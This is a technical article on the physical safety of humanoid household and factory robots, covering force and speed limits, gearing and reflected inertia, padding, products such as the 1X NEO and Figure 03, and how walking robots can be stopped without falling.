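The table uses these figures to estimate what work a robot could still do if its force were limited so that a given person could hold it back. Each row lists tasks the robot could do in addition to those in the rows above.

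| Who must be able to hold it back | Most force it may use | Work it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Most people with disabilities | 22 N | Cupboards and most drawers |
| Average two-year-old girl, pushing | 48 N | An easy refrigerator, an oven door |
| Average three-year-old girl, pushing | 74 N | Dishwashers, spring-loaded doors |
| Typical woman of 80–84, pulling (estimate) | 150 N | Shopping bags, the stiffest refrigerators |
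| Woman at her strongest, sitting | 222 N | Sliding a chest of drawers |
| Man at his strongest | 400 N | A 50-pound box |

Nobody in the table could hold back a robot that used the 589 N needed to lift a person. Tesla's announced carrying load of about 200 N is less than the greatest pull for either men or women, so "most likely overpower" is a fair description for a fit adult in a good position, but it is wrong for small children and for most people over 80.

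The promise also fails for the people who would gain the most from a household robot. The Buffalo team judged the force needed to open a refrigerator excessive for elderly, disabled and very young people. A robot that opens the door for someone who cannot open it has to be stronger than that person, at least while pulling, whatever motor it uses. Such people need protection that does not depend on their strength, such as a stop command or a force limit in the safety controller.

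"Overpowerable" can still be a workable requirement if it specifies a maximum force. The US Code of Federal Regulations sets such a limit for refrigerators, whose doors must open from the inside with a push of no more than 66.7 N at the latch edge. In the study by Brown and colleagues, the average three-year-old could push that hard, but the average two-year-old could not. A robot arm limited to the same force could open every appliance that Mohiuddin and colleagues measured with their luggage scale, but not the stiffest refrigerators in Buffalo.

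The force a person needs to break the robot's grip has to be worked out separately. If skin is about as slippery as the object, a hand that holds an object by friction alone will let a person's arm slide out at a pull roughly equal to the heaviest weight it can hold. A robot that can carry the 50-pound box between its palms could therefore hold a person between them against a pull of up to 223 N, about as much as the women in Das and Wang's study could exert while seated. Fingers that close right around a wrist are harder to escape, because the person must force them open. A designer can make the fingers give way at a low force, but the robot may then drop a heavy bag it is carrying by the handle.

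### Keeping some of the usefulness

The simplest compromise is for the robot to move slowly when it uses a large force. This speed limit can apply all the time, so the robot doesn't need to detect people. At 0.37 metres per second, however, the robot with the box takes 54 seconds to walk 20 metres, compared with nine seconds at the five miles an hour that Tesla announced. Clamping also remains a problem at any speed.

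Delays can erase a robot's cost advantage in a factory. *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes an earlier version of Agility's Digit robot that carries 25-pound baskets at a Schaeffler car-parts plant in South Carolina. The article says each trip takes about a minute and the robot works two four-hour shifts a day, which allows at most 480 trips. If each trip took twice as long, the maximum would fall to 240. Agility said the robot costs $10 to $25 an hour, and an entry-level worker at the plant earns $20 an hour. Halving the output would double the cost of moving each basket, so even at $10 an hour the robot would at best match the cost of a worker who keeps the original pace.

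A robot could instead use its full strength and speed only when nobody is near. If it slows to a sixth of its walking speed whenever someone is nearby, it covers 17 per cent less ground in a day when people are nearby a fifth of the time, and 42 per cent less when they are nearby half the time. These losses may be tolerable in a warehouse aisle, but a robot that helps an old man in his kitchen has a person nearby for nearly all of its useful hours. The method also requires reliable detection of people. The Digit at Schaeffler had no such detection and worked behind a plexiglass barrier.

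Restricting high force to certain postures needs no cameras. The safety controller could read the joint angles and allow 223 N only while the hands are low and close to the robot's body, and a much lower force once the arms reach out. But the robot could then no longer lift a heavy pot down from a high shelf or lean across a bed to move a patient. The controller would also allow the most force where someone could be squeezed between the box and the robot's chest.

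Using two arms halves the load on each hand, which in the box example brings the force on a trapped hand below 140 N. However, it leaves the robot without a free hand. At every closed door it has to put the box down, open the door, pick the box up again and perhaps hold the door open with a foot, which is hard to do while balancing. Two arms can also trap a person between them, while one arm needs a surface such as a wall or a table to trap someone against.

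A more flexible approach is to set a separate force limit for each task. Mohiuddin and colleagues tried something like this on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. They predicted the force for each movement from a human demonstration and stopped the robot if the force at its gripper exceeded 1.3 times the highest planned value. A constant planned pull of 20 N did not open an oven door, and a constant 60 N opened it fairly quickly but made the robot hit the safety limit. A pull that followed the predicted rise and fall opened the door without trouble, although the arm moved at half the speed of the demonstration.

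The weak point is the model's force prediction. The model estimated 38.1 N for opening the dishwasher, but the door took 49.0 N. Under the same rule, the limit would have been 49.5 N, so a slightly stickier seal would have stopped the robot before the door opened. A larger margin avoids such stops but permits more force on anyone in the way. The model tends to underestimate the force needed for the heaviest tasks, which is safer for bystanders but less convenient for the owner.

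A robot should probably refuse some work, such as lifting a person in its arms. Two arms holding up a 60 kg person press on the body with about 295 N each, more than twice the table's limit for lasting force on the chest. Moving differently can't bring the force under the limit, because the arms have to support the person's weight. Care homes already have hoists for lifting people, which spread the weight over a sling. A robot limited to 67 N could fetch the hoist and press its buttons while a human carer fits the sling. A trolley can likewise do much of the work of carrying boxes and needs a push of perhaps 10 N to roll, but something still has to lift the boxes onto it, and it is no help on stairs.

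## Limiting force in the hardware: motors, gears, weight and padding

A force limit that exists only in software stops working when the software fails. Designers therefore try to build part of the limit into the machine, by making a joint too weak to crush a hand or a limb too light to strike hard. Pressing and striking need different remedies, because the force a robot can press with on a trapped person depends on its joint torque and weight, while the force of a strike depends on its speed and effective mass.

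### Small motors, slip clutches and current limits

The simplest way to limit the arm's force is to use a small motor. If the shoulder motor cannot produce more than a certain torque, no command from the neural network can make the arm press harder than that torque allows. A small motor also limits the work the arm can do. It gives less protection than it seems to, because the motor must be strong enough to hold up the arm as well as the load.

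Suppose a 4 kg robot arm, with its centre of mass 30 cm from the shoulder, has to hold an 8 kg shopping bag 60 cm from the shoulder. The shoulder needs a torque of (4 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.6) × 9.81 = 59 newton-metres. When the hand is empty, the motor can use all of that torque to push down, and the arm's weight adds to the push. The hand can then press down with 118 N, and the elbow, at half the distance, with 235 N. A shoulder only just strong enough to hold the bag can therefore make the elbow exceed the 140 N limit for a person's hand trapped on a worktop.

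A slip clutch limits torque, whatever its source. A spring presses together two discs between the gearbox and the limb. The discs turn together until the torque overcomes the friction between them, and then they slide. This also protects against the momentum of a fast-spinning motor, which can briefly produce far more torque than the motor's current does. But the discs wear, so the torque limit drifts over the years. A slip in the arm may also make the robot drop what it is holding, and a slip in a knee could make it fall.

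Limiting the current to the motors is a cheaper way to limit force. An electric motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, so the motor drive, the electronics that feed the motor, can cap both. *AthenaZero* (Morgan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed research robot at the RAI Institute in Massachusetts whose motors could briefly take 130 amperes but whose drives allowed only 70, which gave up nearly half of the available torque. The team had chosen the drives for convenience and regretted the lost throwing power, but a designer could impose the same cap on purpose.

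A cap on motor current counts as a hardware limit only if software cannot change it. If the cap is a number in the drive's memory, a faulty or malicious update can raise it. A fuse or an undersized power supply cannot be reprogrammed, but a fuse has to tolerate the short current peaks of normal work, so it may not blow in time to stop a short, hard squeeze.

Friction in the gears also makes a current limit less accurate. 1X's *NEO's Hands* (2026), the company's description of its new robot hands, points out that at the gear ratios of 100:1 and 200:1 common in robot hands, friction absorbs contact forces before they reach the motor, so the current is a poor measure of how hard the fingers are pressing. When friction is low, the motor can also serve as a force sensor, and 1X and the AthenaZero team both use it that way instead of fitting torque sensors in the joints.

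### Why gears make a light arm hit hard

Most electric motors spin fast and twist weakly, so engineers add gears. With a gear ratio of N, the motor turns N times for each turn of the joint, and the joint gets N times the motor's torque. The drawback appears in a collision. If the joint turns at speed ω, the rotor (the spinning part of the motor) turns at Nω. With a rotor inertia of J, its kinetic energy is

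E = ½J(Nω)² = ½(N²J)ω²

Anyone who stops the limb has to stop the rotor too. At the joint, the rotor therefore resists like an object with inertia N²J, which engineers call its reflected inertia. At a distance r from the joint, it feels like a mass of

m = N²J/r²

For example, a disc-shaped rotor of 220 grams and 6 cm across has an inertia of about 0.0001 kg·m². Behind a 100:1 gear, its reflected inertia is 1 kg·m², which feels like 4 kg at half a metre from the joint. Behind a 10:1 gear, it feels like 0.04 kg at the same distance. When the hand moves at one metre per second, the rotor behind the 100:1 gear carries 2 joules, more than the 1.6 joules the chest may absorb in the earlier collision example. Adding this rotor to the arm in that example would double the arm's effective mass from 4 kg to 8 kg and lower the permitted speed from 0.93 to 0.69 metres per second.

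In *Motor Physics* (2024), Eric Jang of 1X gives a more dramatic example of the same point. A 3 kg wheel turning at 5 radians per second releases 3 joules when it hits a fixed block. Jang then splits the wheel into two 1.5 kg wheels, one driving the other through a 10:1 gear. The lever that hits the block moves as fast as before, but the collision now releases about 150 joules. With a 100:1 gear, it releases 15,000 joules, roughly the energy of a baseball at 1,000 miles per hour.

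The physics is right, but the example exaggerates the danger in a real robot. Jang keeps the wheel 80 cm across at every gear ratio, whereas engineers fit a 100:1 gear so that they can use a small motor. At the same speed, the 220-gram rotor above would carry 12.5 joules, which is still far too much for a person's chest but far less than the energy of a supersonic baseball.

### What a low gear ratio costs

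The change from 4 kg to 0.04 kg also overstates the benefit, because the arm with the 10:1 gear has only a tenth of the torque. To lift the same load, the same motor would have to produce ten times as much torque, which would take about ten times the current and give off about a hundred times the heat, since heating grows with the square of the current. In practice the designer needs a bigger motor.

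*Reacting to Contact* (2022) cites an analysis of real motors in which rotor inertia grew with torque to the power of 1.32. At that rate, a motor with ten times the torque would have about 21 times the rotor inertia, and if it kept its proportions it would be about six times as heavy. Behind the 10:1 gear, the motor's share of the blow at half a metre would fall from 4 kg to 0.84 kg. The reduction is about fivefold instead of a hundredfold, and the designer has to put a much heavier motor somewhere in the robot.

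In an idealised case that Morgan and colleagues mention, motors of equal mass that deliver the same torque at the joint have the same reflected inertia whatever their rotor diameter, so a wide motor with a low gear ratio has no advantage over a narrow one with a high ratio. They argue that low gearing is better in practice because gears add their own mass, inertia and friction.

A low gear ratio also removes the speed limit that a high ratio imposes. AthenaZero's shoulder has a 5:1 gear and turns at up to 66 radians per second, which moves a point half a metre from the joint at 33 metres per second. With a 100:1 gear, the same motor would move that point at no more than 1.65 metres per second, though its rotor would feel like 10 kg there instead of 0.025 kg. The robot has thrown a tennis ball at 30.8 metres per second (69 miles per hour). Such an arm is gentle only at modest speeds, so something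 other than its gears has to limit its speed.

At equal speeds the benefit is real. Morgan and colleagues swung a 1 kg pendulum into the wrist of AthenaZero and into that of a Franka arm, whose gear ratios are at least 80:1. They did this five times with each robot:

| Result of the pendulum test | AthenaZero | Franka arm |
|---|---|---|
| Effective mass at the wrist | 0.83 kg | 3.3 kg |
| Peak force | 124 N | 208 N |
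| Distance the wrist gave way | 115 mm | 14 mm |
| Pendulum after the blow | Kept moving forward | Bounced back |

According to the paper's summary, AthenaZero's effective mass is about a tenth of that of conventional arms, but in this test it was a quarter of the Franka arm's. By the contact formula, a quarter of the mass allows about twice the speed against a chest, which is 2.0 metres per second for AthenaZero's wrist and 1.0 for the Franka arm's.

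The drawback of this lightness is that AthenaZero cannot hold more than 2 kg for long with its arm fully extended. Motors heat up even when holding a load still, and with little gearing they have to push hard the whole time. The robot's software intervenes when a motor passes 80°C. A load of 1.8 kg also made the hand miss its intended position by 12 mm on average, compared with 3 mm when empty. An error of that size hardly matters when carrying laundry but might matter when putting a glass on a crowded shelf.

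### Springs between the motor and the limb

A series elastic joint has a spring between the gearbox and the limb. When the limb hits someone, it slows before the rotor does, compressing the spring, so the rotor's momentum reaches the person gradually and the motor has time to react. The spring lets a designer use a small, highly geared motor and still soften the impact. Its compression also shows how hard the joint is pushing.

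The spring softens the impact only of the mass on the motor's side of it. The forearm, on the other side, still strikes with its full weight. If the arm clamps someone, the motor can keep winding the spring until the motor reaches full torque. Springs also make an arm slow to respond and prone to wobble, because the motor cannot control movements much faster than the spring's natural frequency.

Two research groups tried to make joints soft without making them slow to respond. Zinn, Khatib and colleagues (2002) at Stanford proposed driving each joint with two actuators. Stanford University's *Human Friendly Robot Design* describes them as a powerful but elastic "macro" actuator and a low-powered, highly responsive "mini" actuator, working in parallel. The large one supplies the slow, strong forces that hold up a load, and its spring isolates its inertia in a collision. The small one makes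 the quick corrections that the spring would otherwise smooth out. A later version used air-filled artificial muscles for the strong part and an electric motor for the quick part. The drawback is that every joint needs two actuators, and a humanoid has dozens of joints.

*Safe and Fast Actuators for Machines Interacting with Humans*, by Bicchi, Tonietti and Schiavi at the University of Pisa, describes joints whose stiffness can change during a movement. Such a joint can use two motors that pull against each other through springs that get stiffer as they stretch, much as a person tenses both biceps and triceps to steady an arm. The joint is stiff at the slow beginning and end of a movement, when accuracy matters, and soft in the fast middle, when a collision would do most harm. The Pisa group wanted the mechanics alone to guarantee safety in the worst impact, and used active control only to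 recover performance. The extra mechanism adds weight, and a joint that fails to soften in time will still be stiff when it is moving fast.

Current low-inertia robots seem to use the same principle without most of the machinery. AthenaZero has no springs in its arm joints and no Stanford-style paired actuators. Its designers reduced the moving mass instead, partly because a spring helps only when a person touches the arm beyond it, while light rotors help wherever the person touches it. They could do this because motors and control computers had improved. Fast computers can now supply much of the stiffness that used to come from high gear ratios.

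### Tendons and light limbs

Low gearing requires heavy motors, and the worst place to put them is at the end of the arm, because a part's inertia grows with the square of its distance from the joint. A motor moved from the wrist to the elbow, half as far from the shoulder, adds only a quarter as much to the mass felt at the hand. Tendon drives make this possible by running a cable from a motor nearer the trunk to the joint it moves, as the muscles in a person's forearm move the fingers.

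Ordinary robot arms are heavy by this measure. The Franka arm weighs 11.1 kg beyond the shoulder, compared with 6.0 kg for AthenaZero's arm and 4.5 kg for a typical human arm. The Barrett WAM, a cable-driven research arm with its motors in the base, weighs only 4.8 kg beyond the shoulder, but this design requires complicated cable routes.

Cables stretch, rub and wear out. AthenaZero's finger motors sit in its torso and pull through long sleeved cables like those of a bicycle brake, and friction in the sleeves limited how firmly the hands could grip. 1X advertises that its tendons last 2,000,000 load cycles, but only 100,000 at three times the normal load, according to iFixit's list of the company's figures. If a joint made one heavy movement of this kind a minute, four hours a day, its tendon would last about 14 months. A worn tendon is also a safety problem, because if it snaps, the joint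 goes limp and may drop its load.

### Soft covers

Padding acts like a second spring in front of the flesh. If the back of a hand has a stiffness of 75 N/mm and the pad 25 N/mm, their combined stiffness is 18.75 N/mm, a quarter of the hand's own. The permitted speed in the contact formula is inversely proportional to the square root of stiffness, so the pad doubles it. A chest is as soft as the pad, so the permitted speed there rises by only 41 per cent.

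This pad would have to compress by 11 mm before the force reached 280 N, and a thinner one would be fully compressed before the impact ended. Padding also keeps the pressure from corners and screw heads below the limit, and it can fill the gaps at elbows and knees where fingers might get caught. It doesn't reduce the total force of a sustained squeeze or cover what the robot is carrying.

### The 1X NEO

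The California company 1X has gone furthest in combining these methods in a household product. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced a $20,000 robot with tendon-driven joints, a body of soft lattice-like polymer and a knitted suit. The robot weighs 30 kg, less than half as much as Tesla's 2022 Optimus prototype.

1X had been making the case for this design for several years. Its paper *A Gearless Future* estimates that an 80:1 gear can make a humanoid's foot feel as if it carried an extra 24 kg, compared with 0.5 kg for 1X's own system, but describes no test behind either number. The drive now uses gears, at least in the hands, where the ratios are about 5:1 to 15:1. Slow-motion footage shows the fingers giving way when slapped, hit with a hammer or shut in a drawer. This is good evidence that the fingers are backdrivable, meaning that a push from outside can move them,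 but it shows less about how hard they can squeeze. 1X gives a force of up to 45 N at the fingertip, so four fingers closing together on a trapped hand might exert 180 N.

The NEO is light but strong. 1X says it can lift 68 kg, the same deadlift Tesla announced for Optimus in 2021, and carry 25 kg, which takes about 245 N. An arm's payload is much lower, at 8 kg. The advertised top speeds are more worrying than the loads. Hands moving at 8 metres per second would be at four times the speed permitted for contact with a chest, even if the NEO's arm felt as light as AthenaZero's. At its advertised running speed of 6.2 metres per second, the robot would have about 575 joules of kinetic energy, three times as much as the heavier Optimus at its full walking speed. Mchunu (2026), in *1X NEO Review (2026)*, notes that there is little independent confirmation that the NEO can sustain that speed. At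 its walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, it would have only 29 joules.

A 30 kg robot's low weight probably protects people more than its motors do. With one foot planted 30 cm behind its centre of mass, the robot can push steadily with only about 73 N at a height of 1.2 m before it tips over backwards. That is about half the limit for pressing on a chest, and no software fault can raise it. But this applies only to a free-standing robot. A robot with its back to a wall can push harder, and the force with which two arms can squeeze someone between them does not depend on body weight.

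1X also advertises a Head Injury Criterion below 250, but every robot in DLR's crash tests did well on that measure. Force measurements on the chest, the face and a trapped hand, taken at the robot's normal operating speeds, would be much more informative.

In the best-known independent trial, Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tested the usefulness, not the safety, of a predecessor of the 2026 model. A human operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled the robot throughout. It "nearly toppled over while closing the dishwasher", Stern wrote, as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo* (2025). Notebookcheck's *Humanoid home robot tested* adds that the robot took 67 seconds to fetch a bottle of water, mostly because of the refrigerator door, and could not crack a walnut in its hand. Notebookcheck took the weak grip to be intentional. If so, it may explain the trouble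 with the refrigerator, although clumsy remote control could explain it equally well. Nobody measured the force of a collision. The robot has also had new hands since then, so the findings about its grip may no longer apply.

Hardly any record exists yet from customers' homes. 1X opened a factory in Hayward, California, and aimed to build 10,000 robots there in the first year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. The first ones went to the company's laboratory and to internal home testing. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gave the end of 2026 as the target for the first private deliveries. On 9 October 2026 Mchunu still described the NEO as available for pre-order. Two weeks later, Компьютерра published *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*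 (2026), a Russian article whose title translates as "Humanoids have finally reached people's flats, but with one awkward catch". The catch is that an operator wearing a headset controls the robot. Even if some customers have received a NEO by now, a few weeks of use would not reveal a rare injury.

### The Figure 03

Figure AI has changed less of the underlying machine, as far as its published description shows. Its Figure 03, introduced in October 2025 for homes as well as factories, has foam of several densities at the points where it might pinch someone, and washable textiles in place of hard machined surfaces. It also weighs 9 per cent less than the Figure 02. Each fingertip can sense a force as small as the weight of three grams, which helps the hand hold fragile objects but does not protect a person hit by another part of the robot, such as an elbow.

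The announcement doesn't give a contact force, gear ratio or absolute weight. Robozaps' *Figure 03*, a reseller's page, lists a weight of 61 kg and a payload of 20 kg. If these figures are right, the Figure 03 weighs twice as much as the NEO, and in the same stance it could push steadily with about 150 N, slightly more than the limit for a chest.

Figure also says that the actuators can run twice as fast as before, so that the robot can pick and place items more quickly. Doubling a limb's speed quadruples its kinetic energy, so even with 9 per cent less mass, a limb at its new top speed would carry about 3.6 times as much energy as its predecessor. Foam can absorb some of that energy, but whether the robot is gentler overall depends mainly on the speed its software allows near people.

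Soft covers on a robot do not protect people from the objects it holds. The Figure 02's main factory job was inserting sheet-metal parts for welding at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where it helped to build more than 30,000 cars over ten months. A padded forearm is safer than a bare one, but the dangerous edge in that job is on the sheet metal. BMW Group concluded that humanoids can do such work safely, and describes the soft components of the Figure 03 as a safety improvement. No independent measurement of the Figure 03's contact forces seems to be public, and a lawsuit against the robots' maker also concerns their safety.

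### Which limits depend on software

An assessor has to know which of a robot's advertised limits would survive a software fault. The same property often has a hardware limit and a much lower software limit:

| Property | Fixed by the hardware | Set in software |
|---|---|---|
| Steady push | Motor size, clutch, fuse, body weight | Current limit in the motor drive |
| Speed of a limb | Supply voltage, gear ratio | Speed limit in the controller |
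| Mass felt in a first blow | Limb weight, rotor, gear ratio | Nothing |
| Pressure on the skin | Padding, rounded edges | Choice of which objects to pick up |
| Where the robot goes | Closed doors | No-go zones on a map |

Software can make an arm feel lighter, but only after the initial impact. It measures the force and drives the motor so that the limb gives way faster than it would on its own. Morgan and colleagues cite work in which this reduced the motor's apparent inertia by a factor of about four to six. Stronger feedback risks making the arm unstable.

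The NEO's light limbs reduce the force of a collision at any speed, but its motors can move a hand at 8 metres per second unless something else limits them. The Robot Report describes no-go zones, areas of a home that the robot will not enter, but these work only while the robot's map and software are correct. Remote control by a person in a headset does not remove the risk, since the operator can also swing an arm too fast.

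A designer could reduce the arms' top speed by giving them a lower supply voltage, because an electric motor's top speed is roughly proportional to voltage. Halving the voltage would roughly halve the top speed, whatever the software did. The arms would also be slower when the robot needs to move them quickly, for example to keep its balance. This still looks like a good trade for a household robot, since few chores need a hand that moves at 8 metres per second.

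### What a light, yielding robot can still do

The legs cannot be weak, because at every step one leg supports the robot's whole weight, about 294 N for the NEO and 539 N with its maximum load of 25 kg. If the robot steps on the fingers of a child sitting on the floor, the fingers bear that weight however gentle the arms are. *Tello Leg* (2022) explains that a robot that moves dynamically needs limbs that deliver large forces relative to the machine's total mass, which is the opposite of what a designer wants in an arm beside a person.

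According to *Design and Analysis of a Nonlinear Parallel Mechanism Coupling* (2026), a lower effective mass at the foot allows faster steps and softer impacts. The Tello design lowers this mass by having two motors share two joints. When only one joint needs a large torque, both motors help drive it, so each needs only half the gear ratio. Halving the ratio cuts each motor's reflected inertia to a quarter, so the pair has half the reflected inertia of one motor at the full ratio. This softens the impact of a swinging leg but does not make the standing leg any lighter.

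Hardware limits on the arm, like a force limit, do not prevent injuries from hot or sharp objects in the hand. 1X shows the NEO's hands pouring tea from a kettle and using a screwdriver. A screwdriver with a blade 6 mm wide and 1 mm thick, pushed against someone with the 45 N force of one NEO fingertip, exerts a pressure of 750 newtons per square centimetre, more than six times the limit at the breastbone. To prevent such injuries in hardware, the designer would have to make hands that cannot hold a kettle or a screwdriver, and few people would buy a robot like that.

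Finally, a robot keeps its momentum when its power is cut, and the low friction that lets a person push the arm aside also lets it keep swinging. A raised arm falls without power, and a hand that drops freely through half a metre reaches about 3 metres per second, three times the speed allowed when the empty 4 kg arm hits a chest. A brake on each joint could hold the arm up, but the arm would then no longer give way to a person caught underneath.

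## Designing what the robot does when told to stop

A walking humanoid falls over without power, so its designer has to plan a sequence of movements for stopping and make sure that enough of the robot still works to carry them out.

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest, then cuts it. A category 2 stop brings the machine to rest and leaves the power on. An emergency stop, which a person triggers by hand, must be category 0 or 1. A protective stop, which the robot's own safety system triggers, may also be category 2.

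### What each stop does to a walking robot

Suppose a 65 kg robot is walking at one metre per second with a 22.7 kg box between its palms. The stop command arrives when the robot is on one leg, with its body directly above that foot.

In a category 0 stop, the motors lose their torque within milliseconds. The supporting knee starts to fold, and the other leg can no longer swing forward to catch the body. Even if the knee stayed stiff, the robot would topple like a pole. Its centre of mass, 0.9 m above the floor, would be about 35 cm in front of the foot after 0.3 seconds, and the robot would hit the floor after roughly 0.7 seconds. The palms also stop pressing on the box, which falls one metre and lands with 223 joules of energy.

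If the robot loses power while holding someone's wrist, backdrivable fingers go slack and let go. Friction may keep fingers with a 100:1 gear closed, in which case the falling robot drags the person down with it. Any hand that can keep hold of an object such as a glass during a power cut carries this risk.

In a category 1 stop, the robot has to finish its step first. To come to rest, it must put its foot down ahead of its centre of mass, at a distance of

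d = v√(h/g)

where v is its speed, h is the height of its centre of mass and g is 9.81 m/s². Engineers call this spot the capture point. It is 30 cm ahead at one metre per second, and 68 cm ahead at the five miles an hour that Tesla announced for Optimus. If a chair leg is in the way, the robot needs another plan. Once the foot is down, the robot slows, brings its weight over both feet, and can set down the box or open its hand. Then the power goes off, and a robot that is merely standing collapses after all. A category 1 stop therefore has to end in a posture that the robot can hold without power, such as sitting, or with brakes on the leg joints.

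A category 2 stop begins in the same way but leaves the robot standing under power. The robot keeps hold of the box, and of the person, unless the designer has programmed it to let go. Keeping the power on avoids a fall, but it also means a software fault could set the robot moving again.

The robot's arms and legs can stop in different ways. If the robot is pressing someone against a wall, its arms could go slack at once while its legs keep balancing, so the person doesn't have to wait for it to finish its step. But slack arms would be dangerous if the robot were helping an old man out of a chair. The robot can't determine from the word "stop" alone whether a person needs to be released or supported.

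### How much energy a fall releases

A falling robot releases energy equal to its weight times the drop of its centre of mass. For a 65 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.8 m, this is

E = mgh = 65 × 9.81 × 0.8 = 510 joules

The chest in the earlier collision example may absorb 1.6 joules, about a three-hundredth as much.

Only part of the 510 joules reaches a bystander, mainly because the robot hits a standing person early in its fall. Suppose it tips over like a uniform pole 1.8 m long, towards someone half a metre away. When it reaches the person's chest, 1.3 m above the floor, its centre of mass has dropped by only 7 cm and released 44 joules. The person recoils, so by the two-mass formula about 22 joules go into the chest. This is still more than thirteen times the permitted amount, and the robot's weight keeps pushing until the person steps aside or falls too. Most of the remaining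 energy goes into the floor and the robot's joints and covers.

A child sitting on the floor is in more danger because the robot falls much further before hitting them, and the floor prevents the child from recoiling.

Zanella and colleagues point out that pain does not rise in proportion to energy, because nerve endings respond to how quickly and how unevenly the flesh deforms. Energy predicts injury better than it predicts pain.

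Falls are also prominent in the one attempt to catalogue what goes wrong around humanoids. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) classified 126 hazardous events, and the largest group was falls onto a person, with 18. Seven were control or power faults, and six were mishaps during a stop or restart, such as a delayed stop. Half of the events came from online videos and the rest from research papers and demonstration reports, so these shares don't indicate how often such accidents happen at work.

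### How Agility changed Digit's stop

Agility Robotics had to solve this problem for paying customers. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of its Digit robot had only a remote emergency stop for functional safety. A person could stop the robot from a distance, but only after noticing that something was wrong.

The company then added an external safety controller, a separate computer that communicated with the robot, and Digit fell when communication failed. A safety link normally treats a lost signal as a command to stop, because the robot cannot tell whether the signal has dropped out or someone is trying to stop it. If the only available stop cuts the power, every dropout can make the robot fall. This rule probably caused Digit's fall, although Agility doesn't explain the mechanism.

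The next version of Digit had the safety controller inside the robot. It also had a category 1 stop, so a lost connection now led to a controlled stop instead of a fall. When Agility Robotics announced these features in March 2025, it said that the controller's safety functions met performance level d. The company also added an emergency-stop button to the robot and another to a wireless handheld control pendant.

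Agility's announcement said that the button would "immediately halt" all movement, but heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reported that pressing it keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling over. Only heise's description fits a category 1 stop. The announcement didn't give a stopping time or a final posture. The safety controller's level d rating also doesn't establish how reliable the balancing software is, which has to keep the robot upright while it stops.

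Agility did not think the new system was enough to protect people nearby and kept every working Digit in a workcell. In July 2025, Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* still described Digit as limited to defined work zones.

### Why a controlled stop is hard to certify

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Siemens engineers Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) tried to find exactly where certification fails. They placed a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, in a partly enclosed cell with ordinary industrial safety equipment. They connected a light curtain, which detects anyone who crosses its beams, and an emergency-stop button to a safety controller that sent the stop command by radio.

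In a comparable Siemens system for ordinary machines, the stop command opens two contactors, heavy-duty switches that cut the power. The whole chain is calculated to fail dangerously about once in 136 million hours. In the G1, balancing software takes the place of the contactors. It runs on a computer without a safety rating, and nobody has established how often it fails. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap", because the usual methods assume that a machine is safe once it is passive.

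The light curtain reacted in 11 milliseconds, but the G1 then took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to come to rest. The team gives a worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds, assuming the radio message arrives within 39 milliseconds. If the radio link has failed, the robot may wait up to 192 milliseconds before treating the silence as a stop command, which brings the total closer to 1.3 seconds.

The team interrupted communication in four ways, three times each, and the robot reached a balanced standstill every time, in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. That is much better than falling over, but twelve successes are weak evidence of reliability. A robot that failed one stop in five would still succeed twelve times in a row about 7 per cent of the time.

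Braking harder doesn't necessarily help, because stopping too abruptly can knock the robot off balance. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their stop to category 1, but category 2 seems to describe it better as long as the robot stands under power. An emergency stop isn't allowed to be category 2.

Whether a stop is safe also depends on when the command arrives. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a G1 take an object from a conveyor cart, carry it away and put it down. They then replayed moments from this task in simulation and triggered a stop at each one, which moved the robot into an upright stance with its arms in a fixed position. The stop led to a collision or a fall in about 35 per cent of the moments sampled evenly from the real robot's recordings.

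The danger was greatest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object, rather than walking. Typically the legs stood still but the arms hit something as they moved to the fixed position. The stopping movement did not account for the surroundings, and one that did could probably avoid many of these collisions.

Sun and colleagues also trained a neural network to warn when a stop would go wrong. On recordings from the real robot, it recognised 94.1 per cent of the unsafe moments but only 70.0 per cent of the safe ones. With a stricter setting, it recognised 99.4 per cent of unsafe moments and 62 per cent of safe ones in simulation. They equate detection above 99 per cent with SIL 2, an industrial reliability grade. This is too generous, because the test covers neither hardware faults nor unfamiliar surroundings. When the simulated floor had more grip, one version of the network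 recognised 74.7 per cent of unsafe moments, down from 88.8 per cent. Ding and colleagues, whose paper shares three authors with this one, later wrote that such a monitor is not enough on its own to make the case for certification.

Nathan Bivans of FORT Robotics, a supplier of robot safety systems, argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* for milder responses before a full stop, such as slowing down, pausing or taking another route. This would suit the picking task, where a short delay might let the arms get clear of the cart. But choosing a sufficient response requires software that can assess the situation, and such software is much harder to certify than a switch.

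### Standing, kneeling, sitting or collapsing

A designer can have the robot end a stop in one of several postures. The standing time in the table comes from Ding and colleagues' measurements on the G1. The other figures are rough estimates for a 65 kg robot about 1.75 m tall.

| Safe state | Time needed | Space needed | Dependence on working motors | Energy left for a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
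| Standing still | 0.3–1.0 s | Room for one more step | Constant | 510 J |
| Kneeling | 2–3 s | About 0.5 m in front or behind | During the descent, then slight | 220 J |
| Sitting on the floor | 3–5 s | About 1 m | During the descent only | 130 J |
| Controlled collapse | Under 1 s | Up to the robot's own height | Brief, to steer and cushion the fall | Almost none |

Standing is the quickest way to stop without falling, but the robot can still lose its balance at any time, and a fall would release just as much energy as before. Brakes on the leg joints would let it stand without power, but with its joints locked it couldn't correct its balance, and a backward push of about 53 N at a height of 1.2 m would tip it over.

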